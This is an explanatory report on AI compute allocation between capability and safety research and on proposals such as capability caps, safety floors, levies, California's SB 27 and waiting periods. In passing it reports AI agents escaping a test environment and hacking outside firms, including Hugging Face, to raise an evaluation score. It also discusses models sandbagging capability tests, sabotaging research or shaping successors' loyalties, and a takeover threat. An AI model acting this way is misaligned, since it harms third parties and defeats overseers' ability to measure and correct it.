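# Moving AI research from capability to safety: what it costs and how it could be verified

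## How AI companies divide their effort between capability and safety

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each divides limited computing power, staff and money among making models more capable, making them less likely to cause harm, and serving users. During 2025 and 2026, researchers, policy groups and several heads of these companies proposed ways to shift that division towards safety. Such a shift, called research redirection, moves computing power, staff or money from capability research to safety research.

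Compute is the computing power of AI chips, measured in chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) sorts a company's compute into three uses. The first is serving customers by running trained models (inference) to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, increasingly with the help of AI agents. The third is safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm and includes alignment research, the attempt to make models pursue what their developers intend.

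Safety research, capability research and customer service all run on the same chips. In the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reported that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If chips stood idle, a company could do more safety research for little more than the price of electricity. When demand exceeds supply, an extra chip-hour for safety has to come either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then goes more slowly. Only taking it from capability research is redirection in the strict sense. Buying more chips helps slowly, since Anthropic procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the machines. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's success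 as dependent on access to compute.

### The safety tax and the cost in progress

People often run two different trade-offs together here.

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the capability, speed or money a developer gives up to make a single system safer. For example, a developer might add a monitor, a second model that reads each action an AI agent is about to take and blocks the dangerous ones. The agent then works more slowly, and each task costs more, for as long as the monitor runs. Engineers can in principle measure this tax by running the agent with and without the monitor.

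If a developer moves a tenth of the chips used for its training experiments to alignment research, its existing models don't get worse, but its next model arrives later. How much later depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because that would require running the same year twice, with and without the change.

The safety tax and the slowdown from redirecting research can even move in opposite directions. Redirected research might slow progress now but lead to a cheaper monitor, which would lower the safety tax later. And a developer might accept a heavy safety tax on every product it sells while devoting nearly all its research to capability. So a low safety tax on one model is weak evidence that redirecting research would barely slow the field, and the reverse inference fails too.

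### What the figures show

The available figures cover two companies and mostly measure spending. Gan compiles them; the first three rows below are based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the others on Anthropic's disclosures.

| Company and period | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development, as a share of compute spending |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development, as a share of compute spending |
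| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development, as a share of compute spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers, as a share of compute spending |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers, as a share of compute spending |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | about 6% | safety work, as a share of research compute |

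The 73 percent is a loose bound. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, and the remaining 73 percent includes free users, staff use of the models, and safety research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion against revenue of $16.286 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the percentage applies to that total expense, at least $6.5 billion went to something other than paying customers. The accounts don't show how much of that was capability research.

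There are other reasons to be cautious about these estimates. Dollars are a poor measure of chip-hours when a company pays different prices for different machines. The shares also change quickly. By these estimates, OpenAI's research share fell by a third in one year. And Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which suggests that it does not keep the kind of accounts that would settle the matter.

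The safety figure is even less reliable, because it rests on best-effort labels for one week of work at one company. Anthropic published it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Taken at face value, it means that safety received 6 percent of the compute used for research, which was itself about 73 percent of Anthropic's total, so safety's share of all compute was roughly 4 percent. Anthropic cautioned that this share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That seems right, since a researcher who reads transcripts for signs of deception uses little compute. But Anthropic also labelled the work itself, and a project labelled as safety can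 make models more capable, an effect known as spillover. The figure could therefore understate or overstate the effort that goes into safety. For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Outsiders can also estimate the split from what companies publish, without access to their internal accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and uses a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerns safety. It then fits a separate trend for each company rather than estimating a single share for the field. The sample, described in *safety blogs*, consists of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic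 and 233 papers from DeepMind. The author advises discounting the gap between DeepMind and the other two, because companies choose what goes on their blogs and a paper index is a different kind of list. A more serious problem is that companies have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results, so a count of publications probably overstates the safety share of the work.

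### Why one company seldom shifts alone

A company's leaders may want to devote more of their research to safety, but whether they do depends on their rivals, as a small example shows.

Two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If both make the same choice, they split it evenly. If one shifts effort to safety and the other does not, the one that shifts keeps 2 and its rival takes 8. Both also live with the danger. Each expects to lose 4 from an AI catastrophe if neither shifts, 2 if one does, and nothing if both do. The numbers are invented. Subtracting the expected loss from the market share gives these payoffs:

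| | B keeps racing | B shifts to safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps racing** | A 1, B 1 | A 6, B 0 |
| **A shifts to safety** | A 0, B 6 | A 5, B 5 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 1 better off by racing. If A shifts to safety, it loses 3 in market share and gains only 2 from the reduction in expected harm. B gains 5 from A's shift, made up of the 3 in market share that A lost and 2 from the safety that A provided. The same is true in reverse for B, so both race and end with 1 each, when they would have had 5 each if both had shifted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies.

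A rule that fined each company more than 1 for racing would change both companies' choices. An agreement might also change them, provided each company could see whether the other was keeping it and would resume racing if the other broke it. This is why much of the argument over redirection is about verification.

The dilemma in this example depends on the size of the expected losses. If they double, to 8, 4 and 0, A gives up 3 by shifting but avoids 4 in expected losses, so A should shift even if B never does. The head of an AI company who thinks the danger is grave but says nobody can move first must therefore also believe something else, perhaps that the company's own restraint would remove little of the danger while others carry on, or that giving up the lead to a less careful rival would add to it. Either could be true, but neither follows from the danger alone. The former Microsoft executive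 Steven Sinofsky was in effect denying that the payoffs look like the first table when he wrote of the companies' plea for help, "They could just stop".

Anthropic's conduct fits the dilemma fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's registration statement to mean that it will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee) but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. On his reading, the company also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Still, companies do sometimes accept delays for safety on their own. Anthropic states that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause model training. A lasting change in how a company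 divides its research would be a much larger concession than these temporary delays.

### How the question reached policy in 2026

How AI companies divide their effort between capability and safety became an urgent question because AI began to do a good part of AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. By August 2026, Claude models led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to an index the company built from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. All of that work still involved humans. Claude models did the grading, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution. In the July week that Anthropic examined, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research compute, twice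 the share used by safety work, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

This does not necessarily make the models themselves improve faster. In August, the think tank IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no recent speed-up. In November, according to AP (2026), the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Outsiders can test little of that finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

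Two events in July brought the issue to the US government's attention. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on an evaluation. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

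The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down later, under rules that bind every company at once, which was less than the reaction to the letter suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Critics answered that China would not wait, and that large companies were asking for rules that would keep smaller ones out.

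In September Amodei went further and called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of rival companies backed him. None of this settled where the freed resources should go. IFP complained that "pacing" could cover many policies and proposed a narrower meaning. Under its definition, governments should encourage companies to move compute and talent out of automated research once that research crosses a danger threshold, and into either safety work or wider use of existing AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined on 29 September, commits them to monitor their models and accept audits but, as Gan points out, reserves no compute for safety research.

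There are four views on what to do next. Some people want a capability cap, which is a maximum share of compute for capability research, or a safety floor, which is a minimum share for safety research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while customers receive 51 percent. Others, including Amodei, would allow further progress only if a developer presents a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or observes a waiting period before using a new model to build stronger ones. A third group wants international agreements that would stop capability research or require it to be done openly. A fourth group thinks governments should not require companies to shift effort from capability to safety.

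Much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether anyone can distinguish safety research from capability research reliably enough to write a rule based on the difference, how much redirecting research would slow progress and reduce risk, and whether an outsider could verify that a company or a rival state had really made the shift. They also disagree about whether the compute should be taken from customers or from capability research.

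## Setting fixed limits on capability compute and minimums for safety work

A numerical rule is the most direct way to resolve the dilemma that keeps companies A and B racing. If the law limits every large developer to the same share of compute for capability research, complying does not put a company behind rivals that also comply.

Such a rule also demands fairly little of the government. Auditors add up chip-hours and compare the total with the limit, so officials don't have to settle how likely a catastrophe is or judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. This is a large part of the case for compute limits in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A compute limit applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't easily use it against one it dislikes, and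 bribing officials to look away is easier to catch than bias in a judgement about risk. Companies can keep selling their existing models, and with chips freed from research they can sell more. The group thinks the US government could begin with almost no further preparation. It also expects American restraint to slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

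### The August 2026 proposal

The August proposal would require a company to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Either minimum alone would slow the field if it were high enough. The AI Futures Project combined them so that companies would keep most of their revenue while safety research grew.

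A company could get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm use its models to write training data, then training on that data itself. The chips that produced the data would be counted as serving customers, even though they were used for capability research. The company could also train on its records of what ordinary customers did. Under the proposal, companies would agree to do neither, and auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that customer work was really for customers.

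The government would raise or lower the minimum percentages over time, based on the abilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones. It would measure those abilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This gives companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch that by briefly training a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

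The group is confident that strict limits would be right from about the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering. In August, its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to impose strict limits right away, but all wanted to pilot a moderate version immediately. They singled out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent as the pilot with the greatest direct benefit.

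### Why the safety work has to be public

A company that must spend a quarter of its compute on safety has an incentive to label its capability experiments as safety research. A regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to prove otherwise, especially since much research advances both safety and capability. The August proposal, which borrows here from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, tries to avoid judging the purpose of each project. Auditors would instead check whether the company has published the work, which is far easier. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

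Suppose an experiment uncovers a cheaper way to train models. If the company has to publish the code and results, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research. A company that wants to get ahead will therefore run that experiment on its capability allocation, where it can keep the result secret. Publication also exposes crude cheating, since anyone, including competitors, can read the code and results from the safety chips.

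Requiring publication probably removes much of the motive to cheat, but not all of it. Under a minimum, the company has to spend the compute on published work either way, so the cost of the compute no longer deters cheating. Its only choice is whether to publish safety results or capability results. If it cares only about its lead, publishing capability results gains it nothing. But publishing them still benefits it if better methods bring the whole industry more customers, or if it can exploit a method sooner or on a larger scale than anyone else. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, though no law required it to.

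Full publication would also do some damage to the safety research. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method teaches a model to hide its intentions have to use that method in the experiment. If publishing the experiment gives the method away, the company will be tempted to run the test on an older one, and the result may not hold for the models that matter most. Stricter publication deters capability work more strongly and makes the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project says it is unsure where to strike the balance. Its best guess goes roughly like this:

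1. The government starts with a low minimum, such as 5 percent, so that little would be lost even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research.
2. By default, a company publishes the results of every job it runs on this compute. It publishes the code as well, apart from exceptions that auditors or officials approve in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
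3. Safety researchers who need to keep more secret can appeal to outside auditors case by case. The auditors see the complete records and make sure that the company publishes any capability progress.
4. The government adjusts these terms until the compute yields safety progress without much capability progress, and then raises the minimum, for example to 25 percent.

The appeals bring back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, because an auditor must be able to recognise capability progress to tell whether a redaction hides it. But the auditor would face that problem only in contested cases. The group regards another design as competitive with its own. Companies would keep the safety work private, while auditors would confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights it produced. The government would then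 set the minimum according to the size of that gain.

### The November 2026 cap

The successor, which Dean and Larsen published in November, replaces both minimums with a single cap on capability compute, for example 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to put something more durable in place.

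The biggest change is that companies would no longer have to publish their safety research. Instead, they would publish accounts of how they use their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work with the help of AI and human reviewers, and report the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would then check the report. Outsiders would also get descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, which the company would draw at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

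This lets safety researchers run experiments with their company's best secret methods instead of outdated ones. But it also requires someone to distinguish capability work from everything else, which the August design tried to avoid. Dean and Larsen use a very broad capability category that includes any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work improves safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact one matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from exempt compute.

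A wide definition of capability work could also discourage some safety research. Research on getting models to follow their instructions more faithfully, for example, can make them both safer and more useful. If it counted as capability work, it would have to compete with training runs for the 15 percent allowed under the cap, and a company short of capability compute might drop it first.

The November plan is also looser about customer data. In August the group wanted companies to promise not to train on it at all. Dean and Larsen instead count the compute behind such data as capability compute. In their example company, it makes up 2 of the 66 percentage points that go to capability before the cap. The August group also assumed federal enforcement throughout, whereas the November disclosures could start voluntarily, and a company that chose to slow down could use them to prove it to its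 rivals. Dean and Larsen would have companies put the disclosures first into the safety frameworks that California's transparency law, SB 53, already requires, and later into financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They argue that nearly any other restriction on AI development needs such accounts too, since a company could otherwise use hidden compute to break the restriction.

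### What a cap, a floor and a levy would each do to one company

A hypothetical company uses 100 units of compute: 70 for capability research, 25 for serving customers and 5 for safety research. This split, which leaves out idle chips and counts misuse monitoring as part of serving customers, is close to Dean and Larsen's example. The table shows one plausible way the company could respond to each rule.

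| Rule | Capability | Customers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Cap: at most 15 for capability | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Floor: at least 25 for safety | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| August minimums: 70 for customers, 25 for safety | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Levy on capability compute | 50 | 45 | 5, plus 20 that the revenue could rent |

The cap frees 55 units but doesn't require the company to use any of them for safety, and in this example the company sells them all. In Dean and Larsen's own example, safety research receives 7 of the 46 percentage points that their cap frees. At that rate, the company in the table would add about 8 units to safety research and end with 13. A cap therefore mainly slows capability research, and the company decides how much of the freed compute goes to safety.

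A floor has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't guarantee that capability research slows down. The table assumes that the company takes the extra 20 safety units from capability research, but it could take them from serving customers and leave capability at 70. The lost revenue would be some deterrent, though a company that expects the next model to decide the race might accept it. Of the rules in the table, only the August pair guarantees both the slowdown and the safety research.

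A levy reduces capability compute by raising its price. Suppose customers pay 10 per unit of compute, and the company values its *x*th unit of capability compute at 24 − 0.2*x*. Without a levy, the company uses 70 units for capability work, because the 70th is worth 10 to it, the same as selling that unit to a customer. With a levy of 4 per unit, the last unit must be worth 14, so the company stops at 50 and sells the other 20 to customers. The government collects 200, enough to rent 20 units for safety research elsewhere at the customer price. Safety research gains as much as under the floor, and somebody other than the company can choose the projects.

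These results depend on how much the company values each unit of compute, which the government can't see. If the company instead values its *x*th unit at 80 − *x*, it also starts with 70 units, but the same levy makes it give up only 4. Companies that think they are racing towards superhuman AI probably resemble the second case more than the first. A cap fixes the amount of capability compute and leaves the cost uncertain, while a levy does the reverse.

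A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a rate below the harm leaves part of it unpriced. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that Pigouvian taxes also fall short of the best outcome when beliefs about the risks differ and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Suppose each unit of capability compute does expected harm of 4 to the public. A worried developer already holds back as though it had to pay 3 of that, while a dismissive developer ignores the harm. A levy of 4 is right for the dismissive developer but makes the worried one act as though the harm were 7. A levy of 1 is right for the worried developer but does little to restrain the dismissive one.

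Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial results to decide on public release or withdrawal. Their model is about releasing an algorithm, so it doesn't directly show how to divide research compute, but developers' hidden beliefs about risk are also a problem for a levy. They are less of a problem for a cap, which holds a dismissive developer to the limit and doesn't affect a worried one that is already below it. The government still has to set the limit at the right level.

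The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would be easier to run than a levy on capability compute, because nobody would have to classify what the chips were doing. But because it would apply to every use, it would make customer service and safety research more expensive along with capability research, and so would do little to change how a company divides its compute. Its main contribution would be revenue, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* treats as a legitimate second purpose of taxation because the money can help deal with a harm even when the tax doesn't make those responsible bear its full cost.

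### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would write a capability cap into law. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail and list many defects in *Analyzing SB 27*, another AI Futures Project publication. They advised the Secure AI Project on the bill and want it to pass, which makes their criticism more believable.

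The bill covers a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

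From 1 April 2027, these companies would face two limits. The first is a maximum share of compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a deployment lag. For a period after a new model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) last changed, the company could not use the model to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve the company's architectures or training. The bill doesn't specify the percentage or the length of the lag, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be.

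During the lag, a company may still run the new model for safety and security, as well as train it, evaluate it and serve it to customers. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the monthly reports required by the bill would list compute for risk mitigation separately from research and development and from customer service. This suggests risk mitigation would not count towards the cap, but it doesn't settle hard cases, such as a new model that helps with an alignment experiment and may also find a better way to train. Lifland and colleagues think the definition of the lag is good but perhaps too vague to enforce.

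The bill as introduced contains a cap but no minimum for safety work. Starting in July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could add one, or limit the rate of progress by other means. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The office would also review the cap and the lag every quarter.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the threshold of 10^25 operations. Both limits apply only to work with models above it, and training methods improve so fast that a new model just below it may already be better than the older, larger models that a lag of several months would leave available. A company could then do its research with small models and avoid the lag, and perhaps the cap. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold. Startups could also use the big companies' newest models for AI research without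 a lag, and the results might reach those companies, a loophole much like the one in the August customer minimum.

Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. Companies could choose how to count their operations, and would presumably choose the method that gave the lowest research share. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

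By 9 December the legislature had not begun to consider SB 27. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. The April start looks optimistic. California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) explains that a faster start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the budget or an executive order. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it.

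The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because AI may soon take over its own improvement. He also reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator with links to OpenAI, likes other parts of the bill but is uneasy about capping a fraction of compute.

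### Objections to a constant share

The most damaging objection to holding capability research to a constant share of compute is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the cap, concedes this. Suppose that at full speed AI takes 12 months to reach the next level of ability and then, with AI doing much of the research, only 2 months to reach the one after. A cap that halves the pace adds 12 months to the first stage but only 2 to the second. Yet mistakes are most dangerous in the second stage, when more capable AI could also contribute most to safety research.

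One response is to tighten the cap as models improve, using the measurements in the August proposal or the quarterly reviews in SB 27. This can help only if the government acts quickly when AI is advancing quickly. In the example, even the slowed second stage lasts four months, barely longer than the quarter between reviews. Another response is to add a deployment lag, as SB 27 does. Lifland and colleagues favour combining the two because a cap has a strong immediate effect, while a lag has more effect once AI has automated research.

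Extra time at an early stage is also useful. The AI Futures Project notes that if companies can't stop rivals from stealing or copying their models, it may be better to stay longer at levels where a stolen model does less harm. Starting early would also give officials practice, and a government that plans to wait for the dangerous stage may change its mind or recognise that stage too late. These are decent reasons to begin with a constant share, but weaker reasons to rely on one throughout.

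A constant share is also a poor response to particular dangers. If a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, a 15 percent cap slows the company's research but doesn't require it to withdraw the model. Nor does the cap reward the company for choosing a safer design that costs more to run. The August paper acknowledges this and proposes moving in time to limits on assessed risk. It defends compute limits as a simpler first step, partly because a risk assessment depends on the assessor's judgement, and companies will press assessors to call their models safe.

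A percentage cap allows more capability research as a company grows. The company with 100 units of compute may use 15 for capability research under the cap. If it buys more chips, its allowance rises, and at about 467 units it could again use the 70 it started with. A company that doubled its compute every year would reach that point in a little over two years. The government could instead set an absolute limit or keep lowering the percentage. Under either approach, a company could still accumulate chips in customer service and switch them back to training as soon as the rule lapsed. The AI Futures Project worries about this build-up mainly under international agreements, which could last for years or decades, and less under a domestic rule, which it expects to be short-lived.

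## Making further progress depend on safety evidence or a waiting period

Any cap or floor requires officials to choose a percentage and keep correcting it as models change. The alternative is to let each company divide its effort as it likes, but hold back its next model until there is good evidence that the model is safe. Because the next model then has to wait for safety work, the company has a commercial reason to move people and chips to that work.

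Suppose a company has 10 research teams, and its next model needs 60 team-months of capability work. Convincing an assessor that the model is safe takes another 40 team-months, and the two jobs can run at the same time. Without a rule requiring safety evidence, the company puts one team on safety and finishes the model in under seven months. If it kept that division under the rule, the safety evidence would take 40 months, so it moves teams to safety until both jobs finish together.

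| Situation | Teams on safety | Months until the company can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety condition | 1 | 6.7 |
| Safety condition, teams as before | 1 | 40 |
| Safety condition, after the company moves teams | 4 | 10 |
| Better methods halve the safety work | 2.5 | 8 |
| A lenient assessor accepts 5 team-months of evidence | 0.8 | 6.5 |

The company ends up with 40 percent of its teams on safety, although no official chose that figure. Better safety methods would lower that share and bring the model sooner, so the company gains by inventing them. Nobody has to classify projects as safety or capability research. A broad capability cap might discourage training models to follow instructions more faithfully, but here that training is worth doing if it strengthens the safety evidence.

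Whether this condition shifts research toward safety depends on the assessor. If the assessor is easy to satisfy, the company can meet the condition without moving any teams. If nobody knows how to produce the evidence, adding teams doesn't help, so the company waits.

### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He became convinced this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines.

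He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if researchers used it to advance alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, in his view, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from.

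In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to do this. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators embedded in each company would check its safety practices. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see whether a thief could steal the model's weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

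The government could then stop a company from releasing a model, using it internally or even training it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei adds, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), that these decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The power over internal use matters because a rule covering only public release would not have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, which IFP notes were unreleased.

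Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed much the same principle in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Two close rivals now publicly accept this condition, which makes a binding version easier to imagine, but deciding how much evidence is sufficient is harder.

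### The waiting period

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Lifland quotes Amodei's point that such self-improvement is one end of a spectrum. At the other end, companies have for years used AI to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently, which Amodei does not want to ban.

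A fixed wait matters more the faster AI improves. If a company finishes a better model every six months, a 60-day wait leaves its researchers one model behind for about a third of the time. If it finishes one every two weeks, they are always about four models behind. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development therefore have little to lose from the rule, as the AI Futures Project pointed out in August when it suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. The group also argued that a wait would delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims, and that the public would probably encounter each new model before it was used for AI research, which would give society more time to respond.

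The wait has a weaker effect on how a company divides its effort, because safety work can't shorten it. It does give safety researchers first use of the best model, since Amodei's restriction covers only capability research. Meanwhile, capability researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. This is the main reason Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect the wait to delay ASI by about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

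A waiting period also brings back part of the classification problem, because auditors must decide whether a model's work is helping with capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait, unless the agency added the steps together.

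### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has similarly delayed its next flagship model.

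Amodei said the delay helped Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to safety. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the 10 teams, but it is modest evidence. Much of the work protects the model from theft, which is valuable but doesn't make the model behave as its developers intend. The number of issues is also a poor measure of how serious they were. And Anthropic itself decides when it is satisfied, so it doesn't have to convince a sceptical outsider.

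It is also unclear how much difference the delay made. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during it. Both could be right, since a late product can hurt a company commercially even if the research behind it hardly slows.

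Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, far fewer than the 60 to 90 its chief executive recommends for everyone. One would expect this gap from the prisoner's dilemma, and *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the same pressure on every frontier company.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can reduce safety, but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think raising rivals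 to it justifies the extra speed. The recruiting story suggests that companies will copy practices that require little sacrifice, but it is much weaker evidence that they would copy a long delay.

### Conditions that take effect only at a threshold

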